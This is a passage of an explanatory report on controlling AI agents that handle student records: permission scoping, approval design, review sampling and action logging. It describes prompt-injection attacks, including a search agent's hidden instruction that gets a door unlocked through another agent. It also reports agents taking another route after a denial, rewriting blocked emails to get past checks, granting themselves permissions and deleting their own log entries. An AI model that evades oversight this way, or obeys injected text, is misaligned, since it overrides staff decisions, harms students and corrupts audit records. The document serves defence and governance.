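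These results come from a deliberately lax configuration that approved every expansion automatically. With a person reviewing the initial rules and each expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded, and only 6% of rule changes were expansions. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile text in a tool's output may lead Progent to relax its own rules. Requiring human approval largely answers that objection, provided the approver reads each expansion before accepting it.

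These tests provide little evidence about over-reading, though, because they measure whether an attacker gets the agent to do something harmful. On AgentDojo, the researchers also let agents use non-sensitive, read-only tools freely. A registrar who copied that setting for student records would leave much of the over-reading problem unsolved.

AC4A attaches permissions to records instead of tools. The application's developer arranges its data as a tree, for example a calendar by year, month and day, and writes a function that works out which branches a call needs. AC4A blocks the call if the agent lacks any permission the call needs. In a calendar demonstration, an agent with permission to read June 2026 could not read July or add an event in June. The same permission applied whether the agent used a programming interface or a web page. Sharma and Grossman give worked examples like this one,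 but no measured success rates.

In AC4A, permission for a branch covers everything below it, including parts that a developer adds later. This saves work in a calendar but is risky in a student file. If the university gave an agent permission for the branch "student" and later put disability assessments under it, the agent would gain access to them without anyone deciding that it should. The university should therefore give the withdrawal agent permission for specific lowest-level branches, such as status and leaving date.

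*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a system that tracks where information has come from. It labels each tool, agent and database by properties such as sensitivity and trustworthiness, and records how information moves between them. One rule blocks any sensitive change that follows from unchecked outside material. On the AgentDojo benchmark, attacks succeeded in 39.1% of cases without a defence and in none with SEAgent. SEAgent also stopped every attack in the InjecAgent benchmark.

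That rule would stop the withdrawal agent from doing its job, because the agent reads a message from outside and then changes an enrolment, which is the pattern the rule blocks. Ji and colleagues found that SEAgent blocked two harmless tasks for the same reason. In these, an agent consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. They suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. A registrar can't sensibly do that for a mailbox that anyone can write to, but could do it for a form that students submit after logging in.

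| Engine | What its rules describe | What happens if no rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | Tools and argument values | It blocks the call |
| AC4A | Parts of the data and operations on them | The developer decides for programming interfaces; on web pages, the item stays visible |
| SEAgent | Paths that information takes | It allows the call |

Only Progent follows the principle of fail-safe defaults throughout. For a task as regular as a withdrawal, a person could write a Progent-style rule once and have ordinary software fill in the student number each time, so no language model would be needed to set the policy. Mellafe Zuvic's own tool, ScopeGate, works in roughly this way. It blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get round it. However, an earlier version had let through a payment whose amount was the special value "not a number", which shows that even a short, fixed set of rules needs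 testing with unusual inputs.

### When one agent calls another

The withdrawal agent might pass the fee adjustment to a finance agent. Saltzer and Schroeder use the word "propagation" for handing on access in this way. The safe rule is that rights may shrink but not grow as they pass from one agent to the next. The finance agent then gets only those rights that the withdrawal agent had, that the finance agent is allowed to hold, and that its part of the task needs. Shah and Kathrotia note that ordinary software can check, without calling a model, that the rights passed on are a subset of the first agent's. In their prototype, checking and recording a handover took about 15 millionths of a second.

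Without such a rule, the second agent can become a confused deputy. Ji and colleagues demonstrated this using a web search agent with hidden instructions to ask for the front door to be unlocked. The agent had no access to the lock, so it sent the request to all the other agents. The one that controlled the lock opened the door. With SEAgent in place, the action was blocked because SEAgent traced the request back to an untrusted agent. This was a single worked case, since the researchers found no large benchmark for attacks between agents.

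Agents can divide up work even when each can pass on only the rights it has. The withdrawal agent has no right to change fees, so it can't pass that right to another agent. It can instead be given the narrower right to request a fee recalculation for student 20417 from 3 March, and pass that on. The finance system calculates the amount from its own rules, so neither agent can choose it.

Token exchange can record the whole chain of agents, with each new token listing the earlier agents inside the entry for the current one. Under RFC 8693, however, the receiving system must base its access decision on the principal and the current agent, and treat the earlier agents as information only. The token server therefore has to narrow the permissions when it issues each token, because the receiving system won't use the list to narrow them.

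### Agents that work through a screen

Fine-grained permissions are hardest to apply to an agent that clicks and types in a browser. A tool call that changes a student's status includes the student and the new status, but a click is only a position on the screen, which may be "Save" on one page and "Delete" on the next. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, conclude that writing policies at the level of clicks and keystrokes makes no sense. Progent doesn't cover agents of this kind.

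Christodorescu and colleagues point to ceLLMate, a system that checks the messages the browser sends to the website. Whatever the agent clicks to change a status, the browser eventually sends a request for that change, and a rule can refer to that request. ceLLMate relies on information from the website's developers, so a university that buys its student information system would need the supplier's help.

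AC4A uses a configuration file to link parts of a web page to permissions, and it covers whatever the agent may not see with a dark box before the agent sees the page. Sharma and Grossman built a working file for Microsoft's Outlook calendar without Microsoft's involvement, but they warn that such files can stop working when the site changes. AC4A leaves visible any part of the page that matches no entry in the file, so a redesign of the student system could expose a field the office meant to hide.

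Covering the page also leaves the agent logged in as a clerk with access to 30,000 files, and the student information system will answer any request that gets past the cover. A university that needs a screen agent should at least give it a separate account with a restricted role, so that the system never sends it the medical pages. Such roles usually cover one kind of work for all students, so the agent would still have far more access than a token for one student allows. Shah and Kathrotia say the evidence is thinner for web and desktop agents than for coding agents, which is another reason to use the programming interface where one exists.

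### Why scopes tend to widen

Narrow scopes take work. Sharma and Grossman regard writing and maintaining the links between data and permissions as the main practical limitation of AC4A, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* describes writing Progent's policies by hand as error-prone. For a registrar, however, the work grows with the number of kinds of task, and one policy covers all 1,500 withdrawals. Policies are probably worth writing for withdrawals, transcripts and changes of address, while a clerk can handle a request that arrives twice a year. A language model can also write a first draft. On AgentDojo, the rules that GPT-4o wrote from the user's request alone, with no later changes, cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 2.5%.

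A scope that is too narrow makes the agent fail, and someone complains the same day, but one that is too broad causes no visible failure. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that normal use doesn't reveal unwanted access, because people doing their jobs don't usually try it. An office that only responds to complaints will therefore widen its scopes over the years and never narrow them. The registrar can counter this by regularly making requests that should be refused, such as for another student's record, a medical letter or a change with an expired token, and checking that they fail.

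A more fundamental difficulty is that nobody can write a precise policy before knowing the task. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast agents with phone apps, whose developers know in advance what the app will do. In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on an item in a software project and then to summarise the same item. The first task needs permission to write and the second only to read. By the time of the second request, the agent has already read outside material that could influence a new policy. A general assistant for university staff has this problem constantly, but a withdrawal agent mostly avoids it because every case follows the same five steps.

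But even a withdrawal can need something unexpected, such as an adviser's note that the student has changed their mind. The agent could ask a person to expand its scope, as in Progent. Or the advising system could keep its notes private and tell the agent only whether anyone has added a note about the withdrawal since the student submitted it. Saltzer and Schroeder described this approach in 1975, using the example of a program that gives out the average of a set of figures but not the figures themselves. If there is a new note, the case goes to a clerk, who reads it. Advisers would have to label their notes for this to work, and some would forget.

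Narrow rights can also get in the way in urgent situations. Hospitals often let clinicians open a record outside their normal rights in an emergency if they give a reason, which the system logs for later review. This practice is called "breaking the glass". Saltzer and Schroeder used "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before gaining access. Such a rule leaves room for human judgement about the need for access and discourages abuse. The safeguard weakens if staff break the glass routinely, because misuse is then hard to pick out among the ordinary cases.

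A registrar's agent needs no emergency access of its own, because most withdrawals can wait until a clerk is free. Hospitals have a better case for emergency access, since a doctor with an unconscious patient can't wait for permission. When a rule blocks the agent, it should pass the case to a clerk, who opens the record under their own login. AC4A has an experimental mode in which a language model instead grants whatever permission the agent lacks and the agent tries again. Sharma and Grossman say this mode is not secure, as it only adds a log of what the agent granted itself.

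If the agent leaves too many cases to staff, they may go back to a browser agent with their full login, which would be worse than a slightly wider scope. The registrar can watch for this by counting how often the agent is refused each field. If clerks have to look up the same field by hand in 300 of the 1,500 withdrawals, the task probably needs it, and the registrar can add that field to the token.

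## Which actions may an agent take alone, and which need a person's approval?

A narrow token keeps the withdrawal agent out of other students' files, but still lets it withdraw a student who only wanted to drop a statistics course. A clerk who saw the student's message next to the proposed change would probably notice the mistake. This is the reason to require approval, which is a person's recorded consent to one specified action before it runs. Clerks can't check everything an agent does, so the office has to decide which actions need approval.

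### A ladder of rights

A registrar can rank actions by how hard they are to put right, and give the agent less freedom at each step up.

| Rung | Example in a registrar's office | A reasonable starting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Check a student's current enrolment | The agent acts alone within its scope |
| Draft | Write a letter for a clerk to send | The agent acts alone, and a person decides whether to use the draft |
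| Change what can be restored | Mark a withdrawal as pending | The agent acts alone, and staff check a sample |
| Change what can only be offset | Send the letter, or bill the student | A person approves each action |
| Act irreversibly | Send a transcript to an outside address | The agent prepares the action, and a person carries it out |

The University of Arizona's pilot agent is on the second rung when it drafts a message for a coach to review and send.

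Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, propose a similar scale for public bodies and other regulated organisations. It runs from a model that only works on text someone supplies, through reading outside sources, to making changes that are easy to undo and then changes that are hard to undo. They use a separate five-level scale for the person's role, from giving every command to only monitoring. The two scales measure different things, since a manager's approval of a letter, for example, doesn't make the letter easier to recall.

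Whether an agent can safely act alone can depend on the systems around it. The registrar can fully restore a student's enrolment status only until the finance and aid offices act on the change. Safin and Balta recommend "write staging", in which the agent creates a provisional record and a separate step makes it authoritative. An agent handling withdrawals would mark the student as "withdrawal pending", and a clerk would confirm or discard the entry. If the agent had misread the request, the clerk could discard the entry and the student would stay enrolled. This works only if the finance and aid systems ignore pending entries, which the university would have to test.

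### What moves an action up or down

Reversibility sets the starting rung, but three other considerations can raise it.

Correcting a misspelt street name and changing an enrolment status each involve editing a single field. But a wrong status may stop a student's funding or put a visa at risk, so changing the status needs more care, even if both edits are equally easy to reverse. The number of records affected also matters. Wrongly marking one student as "left" is a small error, but if an agent does this to 3,000 students, staff may need weeks to find them all.

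Even reading a record can require a higher level of approval if it exposes the contents outside the institution. If the model runs on a supplier's computers, opening a disability file sends its contents to the supplier, and the university can't take them back. Exposure also explains why the same action can require different levels of approval in different offices. In one of Safin and Balta's worked examples, an agent in a public body sorts incoming documents and emails each one to the responsible unit. They class sending as easy to undo, partly because a colleague who receives a misdirected document can correct the error. But a student who is mistakenly sent a letter confirming a withdrawal may believe it and miss an exam.

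It is safer to set the rung by the worst of the four considerations than by their average, which would rate an irreversible disclosure as moderate risk because it concerned only one student. The office should also assign a rung to each type of action in advance, in ordinary software, rather than leaving the choice to the agent, because an agent that misreads a request will probably misjudge its risk too.

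### Stanford's framework

Stanford University's *AI Security Framework (AISF)* ranks whole systems instead of single actions. It covers AI systems that work with administrative data, including enrolment, admissions, staff and financial records, or with other high-risk or health data. Purely rule-based software falls outside the framework and stays under Stanford's ordinary rules for data and access, so an automated workflow with a bad rule for blank cells would not be ranked.

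A companion page, Stanford University's *Know Your Risks*, defines three risk tiers. Low-risk systems only search, retrieve or summarise, have no outside exposure and are easy to reverse. Moderate-risk systems inform internal decisions and make limited use of tools within set workflows. A system is high-risk if it makes tool calls that affect administrative data, works across systems of record without human oversight, or can do things that are hard or impossible to reverse. The withdrawal agent is high-risk because it changes enrolments, even if the registrar could undo every change.

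Each system also belongs to one of three categories, which depend on whom it acts for.

| Category | Acts for | Credentials | Who sees the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | One person | That person's own login | That person |
| Internal workflow | A department or service | A service or departmental account | Staff, faculty and students |
| External-facing | Stanford, in dealings with outsiders | A system account | The public, applicants, patients, donors |

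The table follows the framework, which counts students among an internal agent's audience. *Know Your Risks* instead lists them among the outsiders an external-facing agent deals with. The withdrawal agent works for a department and writes to students, so it could fit either category. Stanford also describes the damage an individual agent can do as limited to its user, which is too optimistic when the user is a registrar's clerk whose login gives access to 30,000 files.

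In Stanford's published table, the route to deployment depends on the system's tier and whether it comes from a third party that Stanford hasn't approved. Everyone who deploys a system in scope fills in a checklist. For Low and Moderate systems, that person can then certify the answers and start at once. High systems, and any from an unapproved third party, also need a Data Risk Assessment, which the university's privacy and security offices carry out. The system's category doesn't affect the route, but mainly determines which controls the owner must set up. An internal workflow agent, for example, needs a list of permitted tools, a test environment, a quarterly review of its access and a tested way to halt it.

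Self-certification has a weakness, because the person who chooses the tier saves time by choosing a low one. Stanford accepts this to avoid a bottleneck, and warns that inaccurate certification can lead to disciplinary action. The warning may deter dishonesty, but it won't prevent mistakes by someone who thinks of an agent as a drafting tool and forgets that it can also set a status.

When agents call other agents, the whole chain is subject to the controls for the highest category of any agent in it. For example, if the withdrawal agent, classed as internal, starts calling an agent that notifies an outside loan company, both would count as external-facing. Without this rule, a department could avoid the stricter controls by splitting a job between two agents. A university that copies the rule should also apply it to risk tiers, so that a harmless-looking agent doesn't stay in the Low tier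 while passing work to one that changes enrolments.

Classification also has to keep up with changes. The owner must reclassify a system in any of these cases:

- It gains access to new data, or to new tools or write permissions.
- Its audience or its use changes, for example when one clerk's agent becomes the whole office's.
- Its model changes materially, or someone rewrites its standing instructions in a way that affects what it can do.
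- It comes under different laws, or a change brings it within the framework for the first time.
- An incident or near miss reveals an unknown risk.

The trigger for a new model is justified because over-reading varied enormously in tests between models given the same tasks. A university could easily miss the change when a supplier replaces the model behind a product, so its contract would need to require notice.

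Stanford states that the framework "is not a policy or a mandate", although the text uses "must" and "shall" throughout. A university that wanted to enforce a similar scheme would probably have to adopt it as policy.

Under the deployment route, a system is approved once, before it runs. For individual actions, *Know Your Risks* advises human approval of external communications, permission changes, publishing, spending, deletions, deployments and every update to a system of record. Under this advice, the withdrawal agent would do only the first two of its five steps alone: opening the request and checking the enrolment.

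### How other universities draw the line

Other universities publish shorter rules, and they differ on when a person must step in. The University of Vermont's *Agentic AI Guidance*, marked as an early release and last updated in August 2026, requires human oversight for data changes, external communications, financial or operational actions, and system changes. A companion page, *Agentic AI Dos and Do Nots*, prohibits unsupervised actions involving sensitive data, autonomous decisions about people, and broad or persistent access. Taken literally, the ban on unsupervised actions covers reading, so a clerk would have to supervise each enrolment lookup.

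The University of Kansas urges units to complete a documented review before they automate advising, admissions, grading, HR or finance. It also tells staff not to let agents control active sessions in critical systems, such as clinical, HR, finance and research systems. This rules out a browser agent that works through a clerk's login to the finance system, but not an agent with its own credential.

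The University of Missouri System's *Responsible Use of AI Tools* has the strictest rule. It requires a person to review any action an AI tool suggests before it is taken, and it bars agentic features that the institution hasn't explicitly approved. The University of St. Thomas' *University Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tiers* (2026) is more permissive. Its third tier, for agents that carry out workflows, combines human approval with limited autonomous action. Its fourth tier, which requires executive review, allows systems to work across the university with little or no human intervention. St. Thomas classifies tools by what they can do, so the same product can move up a tier when someone switches on a connector.

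Some rules for AI tools do not cover agents. Georgia Tech's *AI Tool Approval Standard* (2026) covers only tools that people operate, and leaves autonomous workflows to a separate process. The University of Minnesota's *Artificial Intelligence* page describes security checks on AI functions before use. These checks can show that a tool is safe to connect, but not whether a particular withdrawal is correct.

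Most of this guidance requires human review but does not specify what the reviewer must see. In June 2026, Jisc, the British sector body, proposed a 2026–27 pilot that would examine what meaningful human oversight requires of reviewers, according to Student Voice AI's *Jisc's 'human in the loop' pilot sharpens AI governance* (2026).

### What makes an approval worth having

Before approving a withdrawal, a clerk should see the current record and how it would look after the change. The screen might show student number 20417, the status changing from "enrolled" to "withdrawn", the leaving date of 3 March, and the student's own message.

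Many agent tools show far less. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products consist of a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. One prompt asked for permission to run a setup script. The request looked routine, but approving it allowed any code in the script to run. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts could also show whether an action is recoverable. For a registrar, the prompt could simply show the action's rung on the ladder.

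Ordinary software should build the clerk's display directly from the tool call. An agent that has misread the student's message will also summarise it wrongly, and a clerk who reads only the summary will agree with it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar precaution in an automated checker for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The checker sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but none of the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

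The approval must then apply only to that change. If the agent alters the date after the clerk approves the change, the call should fail. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes CapLease, a system that ties each approval to the person who gave it, the operation, its complete details and the record it affects. CapLease compares these with the actual call before anything runs.

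An approval also needs an expiry time, because the facts can change before the agent acts. If a clerk approves a withdrawal on Monday and the student phones on Tuesday to cancel it, an agent that acts on Thursday will still withdraw the student, because the approval is still valid. An expiry time of one working day would be enough for most withdrawals. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review of 21 research proposals and five commercial agents, in which Michael and Roesner warn that permission set in advance may not fit a later context.

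Finally, someone other than the requester should approve an action. This separation of duties guards against fraud and honest mistakes. If a clerk tells an agent to change a grade and then approves the change, only one person has looked at it. Universities already divide student-record work between offices. Washington University in St. Louis scheduled changes to school staff's security rights in its student system for July 2026, after its accreditor raised concerns (WashU, 2026). An agent shouldn't let staff bypass such a division, for instance by letting a department propose a change and then approve it in the registrar's name.

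For a withdrawal, the student makes the request and the clerk approves it, so two people are involved. This separation of roles is weaker when no one makes a request. McConahay describes student systems in which agents complete multi-step tasks without a member of staff starting them. The approver may then be the first person to look at the case, and needs to know what prompted the agent to act. A second agent is a poor substitute for a second person if both agents read the same misleading text.

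If a person refuses to approve an action, the agent must also not carry it out another way. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents look for another route after someone denies a request. That is useful if the clerk objected only to opening a particular file, but not if the clerk objected to the withdrawal itself. When a clerk refuses a withdrawal, the case should go to a member of staff and the agent should lose access to it.

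### How one approval can run twice

Single-use tokens don't stop an agent from repeating an approved action, because the agent can request a new token. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a user approves one transfer of $500. The transfer succeeds, but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent gets a new token and sends the money again.

The researchers tested models from three families on 282 high-risk actions and made the outcome of each action unclear. In 39.8% of 10,152 runs, the agent proposed an equivalent action again. The rate was 58% after a lost confirmation, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result, and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent. Ordinary work would produce fewer repeats, because most actions get a clear reply. But a registrar's agent will have timeouts, and they are most likely on the busiest days.

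The model can't be trusted to keep count, because a restart or a shortened conversation may remove the record of what it has already done. The count has to be in a store outside the model that survives crashes. For a withdrawal, CapLease would work like this:

1. The clerk approves the change for student 20417, and the server records one permitted use.
2. When the agent asks for permission to act, the server looks up that record. A second request for the same change returns the same record and adds no new use.
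3. Just before the call, the server marks the use as taken. It checks and marks in one indivisible step, so two copies of the agent can't both get through.
4. The call goes to the student information system with a reference number. If the agent has to retry, it sends the same number.
5. The student information system confirms the change, and the server closes the record.

If *b* is the number of uses the clerk approved, the design guarantees that

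effects ≤ calls admitted ≤ uses issued ≤ *b*.

The server enforces the two inequalities on the right. The one on the left depends on the student information system recognising a repeated reference number and returning the earlier result instead of making the change again. In 12,000 tests where researchers killed and restarted the process, no action took effect twice when the receiving system handled repeated numbers this way. Duplicates occurred when it didn't. An older student system may not recognise reference numbers, in which case a clerk should check the record before anyone retries.

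A central ledger with the same counts worked just as well as CapLease, so a university needs to keep these counts but doesn't need CapLease to do it. The software must also recognise equivalent calls, such as two that write the same date as "3 March" and "03/03". With rules written for each tool, the share of equivalent calls it missed fell from 13.9% to 0.9%.

Setting a student's status to "withdrawn" twice has the same result as setting it once, but sending a refund twice does not. Even repeating the status change can do harm if the record has changed in between. Suppose the registrar finds that a student was withdrawn by mistake and reinstates them on Friday, and on Monday a crashed session resumes and uses the old approval to withdraw them again. Shah and Kathrotia tested this kind of reuse after a rollback and found that a log of tool calls alone wasn't enough to detect it. Reinstating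 a student should therefore cancel any approval still open on the case. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) adds that cancelling an approval blocks a retry but doesn't show whether the original request went through, so the clerk still has to check.

### Approval fatigue

These safeguards ensure that the agent does only what the clerk approved, but not that the clerk read it. The best figures on whether people read what they approve come from software development, where agents ask for permission many times a day.

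Users of Claude Code accept 97% of its permission prompts, compared with an earlier figure of 93%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts concern safe commands, which a careful user would also accept, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which it replaced the text of one prompt partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

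Anthropic sells the checker that did so well. The testers also had less at stake than staff working on real records, and a shell command is harder to read than a change of enrolment status. Still, the fall during a session should concern any office that plans to have clerks approve hundreds of changes in a row.

Attention can also fade over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, 11,429 reviews in all. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second, and comments per review fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, and the study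 didn't directly measure code quality. But the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to have the largest drops in comments, which looks more like fading attention.

In 80 of the file-damage reports, users had let the agent approve its own actions, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* attributes repeated approvals partly to fatigue and pressure to deliver, so it may be a mistake to design a tool that treats them as a sign of trust and stops asking. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users switched on automatic approval more often, but also interrupted the agent more often. Watching and interrupting may work for a programmer with one agent on the screen, but it won't help a registrar whose agent finishes a batch overnight.

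People may pay more attention when they are asked to approve fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of single permission requests, though part of the gap is surely because people have opinions about plans. This approach suits the spreadsheet of 3,000 returning students well. Instead of 3,000 prompts, the registrar could see one proposal: "Treat a blank cell as 'left'. This will change the status of 900 students." Most registrars would stop when they saw that number. The approval would have to cover that exact list of 900, so that the agent couldn't add names later. Stanford University also recommends a dry run, in which the agent goes through the task without changing live records.

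### Reviewing the riskiest 5%

Reviewing the hypothetical university's 1,500 withdrawals a year takes 50 hours at two minutes each. An office has time for that and should probably check all of them. Requests to withdraw from a single course are far more common. If 600 arrive each day in the two weeks before the deadline, reviewing them all takes 20 hours of staff time a day, or about three people working full-time. If clerks review only the riskiest 5%, they have 30 cases a day and finish in an hour.

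Safin and Balta describe a public body where staff at first confirmed every document the agent sent out. As the software that sorted the documents became more accurate, the team dropped that step and had staff review only cases where the software's confidence score fell below a set threshold. Safin and Balta give no error rates from before or after the change.

The danger is that an agent can be confident and wrong. If it misreads a request to drop statistics, it may not flag the case as unusual, and the case will be among the 570 that nobody checks. Automated checkers can make similar mistakes. In an early test, Anthropic's checker missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses the researchers examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic still advises people to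 review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A registrar can reduce the problem by ranking cases with fixed rules instead of the agent's confidence, for example by sending every withdrawal from the whole university to a clerk.

Clerks can estimate how many errors the risk ranking misses by also checking a random sample. Each day, they check the 30 riskiest cases and another 30 picked at random from the remaining 570, which brings the work to two hours. Suppose that over ten working days they find 40 errors among the 300 risky cases and 4 among the 300 random ones. Four in 300 is 1.3%, which suggests about 76 errors among all 5,700 cases outside the risky group. Checking only the riskiest cases would then have caught 40 of roughly 116 errors, or about a third.

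That estimate is rough because the sample contained only four errors. The true number among the 5,700 could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 190. Even if the sample had contained no errors, the error rate could still be up to 1%, or 57 students. The registrar can narrow the range by sampling more cases, and should sample more whenever the agent's model or instructions change. If the withdrawals stay pending until the end of the day, the clerks can correct the errors they find before other offices act on them.

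Sampling only works if the clerks read the cases properly. For the random sample, a clerk could decide what the student wants from the message alone, before seeing what the agent proposed. The office can also add a few deliberately wrong proposals to the queue and count how many the clerks catch, as Anthropic did with its testers. The software must prevent these planted errors from changing the live system if a clerk approves them. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long unbroken runs of approvals. If clerks start to miss the planted errors, shorter review sessions will probably help more than more prompts.

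## What must an action log record, and how can its completeness be checked?

In the course-withdrawal example, clerks who reviewed only the riskiest 5% of cases would have missed about 76 errors in ten days. If a student affected by one of these errors complains in May, the registrar must find out what the agent did in March and whether it did the same to anyone else. The main evidence is the action log, which records what an agent read, changed and sent, what the system refused, and who authorised each action and when. Most research on such logs is about whether someone could alter them unnoticed. It is harder to check whether the log was complete in the first place.

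### What each entry should contain

An investigator needs to know who acted, for whom, on which record, under which permission, from what input and with what result. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) has a similar list and adds the policy the system applied. This sample entry records the withdrawal agent's change to the status of student 20417.

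| Field | Sample entry | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 48,213 | Revealing gaps |
| Time | 3 March 2026, 10:14:07 | Putting events in order |
| Case | W-0612 | Linking the five tool calls of one withdrawal |
| Agent | Withdrawal agent | Who acted |
| Principal | Registrar | For whom |
| Calling agent | None | Tracing work that one agent hands to another |
| Model and instructions | Model M, version 3; instructions, version 14 | Finding other cases with the same fault |
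| Operation and record | Change status and leaving date, student 20417 | What the agent tried to do |
| Permission | Token T-9931, valid until 10:20 | What the agent was allowed to do |
| Approval | A-4471, clerk 31, 10:12 | Who agreed to this change |
| Input | Withdrawal form F-2088 | What the agent acted on |
| Values before | Enrolled; no leaving date | Restoring the record |
| Values after | Withdrawn; 3 March | Seeing the change |
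| Decision | Allowed under rule 7 | Separating permitted calls from refused ones |
| Result (follow-up entry) | Confirmed, reference R-55102 | Matching the entry to the database |

Logs often leave out the details of a call. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that shows a database query but not what the agent asked for or what came back, so nobody can reconstruct the action. Even new standards can have this gap. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that the minimum log fields in a draft internet standard from September 2026 include the requested action but not details such as the recipient. From an entry that reads "sent email", nobody can tell whether a transcript went to the student or to a stranger.

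The log must cover reads as well as changes. The entry for a read should name the fields that the system returned without copying their contents, or the log becomes another store of sensitive information. The entry can include a fingerprint of the contents, which is a short code that software computes from the text, to show later which version the agent saw. For short values, the software should compute the fingerprint with a secret key. Otherwise anyone who can read the log could work out a student's status by computing the fingerprints of "enrolled", "withdrawn" and the few other possible values.

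The log should also include refusals and retries. In another of Nian and colleagues' examples, a policy check blocks an agent's email, and the agent rewrites it and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell a routine message from an attempt to get round the rule. A registrar who saw forty refused requests for medical letters in one morning would have good reason to look for a planted instruction.

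Automatic checks are much less useful when a log omits approvals and times. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) applied five general safety rules to recorded agent runs from existing benchmarks. The rules flagged about 70% of the attacks, but also 29.3% of the harmless runs. The records rarely included approvals and never included times, so the rules could do little more than flag risky types of action. A registrar with such a log would get a warning about every withdrawal, including the ones a clerk had approved.

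Stanford University requires that staff can trace every action to the agent, the person accountable for it, and the version of the model and prompt in use. Recording the versions helps staff find related errors. For example, if the supplier replaced the model on 1 March and the new model confuses courses with programmes, the registrar can list every case the new model handled.

Nian and colleagues prove that if a log lacks a field that a rule depends on, nobody can check the rule from that log, however many entries it holds. An office should therefore decide which rules it wants to check before it decides what to log. To check the rule "a clerk approves every withdrawal before it takes effect", the log must record who approved the withdrawal, the exact change they approved, and the times of the approval and the change.

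### Why the staff member's name is not enough

When an agent works through a clerk's login, the student information system records everything the agent does under the clerk's name. Suppose the agent makes 900 changes in one day and the clerk makes 40. The system shows 940 changes under the clerk's name. If the agent misread a spreadsheet, the registrar can't reverse its changes without sorting through the clerk's as well. The clerk also can't show which changes the agent made.

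Zhao describes a hypothetical case in which a firm's mail server shows four emails from an agent's account but the agent's log contains three. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypasses the log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have sent the email. Because people share the account, the mail server's record can't show which of these happened.

Stanford University warns that treating agents as "anonymous extensions of human users" makes it impossible to respond to incidents. Its framework still lets an individual's agent use that person's login, and therefore authorises such agents to do less. But that restriction doesn't help an investigator separate the agent's changes from the person's. The framework also has yet to finish a rule that an agent should log both the agent that called it and the person who started the work. Without such a rule, an investigator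 might trace a fee change to the registrar but not to the withdrawal agent that requested it.

### How much fuller records help

In a November 2026 study, Shah and Kathrotia tested a much more detailed log. It covers tool calls and what they call state transfers, the other points where information enters or leaves the text the model works from. These include reading a document, summarising a long conversation, saving a note for a later session and handing work to another agent. At each transfer, the software records where the text came from, what the transfer left out and which approval applied.

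Suppose a student asks to withdraw from a course but adds, "Please don't process this until I've seen my adviser," and the software later leaves that sentence out when it summarises the conversation. A log of tool calls would show an ordinary withdrawal, but a transfer record could show that the summary left out the student's condition. Such omissions seem common. Shah and Kathrotia cite a benchmark on which summaries kept an average of only 17% of users' constraints.

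They ran 240 trajectories, which are recorded sequences of agent steps. Half were harmless, and the other half contained six kinds of fault, including dropped conditions, forged sources and reused approvals.

| What the software recorded | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% |
| Standard traces of the agent's steps | 23.3% | 35.0% |
| State transfers, with fixed rules as the only check | 91.7% | 0% |
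| Full state-transfer records | 98.3% | 0% |

Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the record format, which has fields for exactly these kinds of fault. The 98.3% therefore shows that the format works as intended, but is weak evidence of how many faults it would catch in a real office. The low figure for tool calls is more informative, because analysis cannot recover a dropped condition from a log that never contained it.

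Storage is not an obstacle, since a record took up 524 bytes on average. If the withdrawal agent makes five calls for each of 1,500 withdrawals and every call needs two entries, a year's log takes up about 8 megabytes, not counting the forms and letters it refers to. A registrar can also reduce the number of transfers that need logging by using an agent that starts each withdrawal afresh, keeps no notes between cases and never has to summarise a long conversation. Such an agent has fewer chances to lose a condition.

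### Who should write the log?

The software around the model should write the log, because every tool call has to pass through that software. Shah and Kathrotia's reason is that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. The agent's credential must also not allow it to change the log. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) cites a study in which agents deleted entries from their own logs when asked, and also did so unprompted when it raised their reward.

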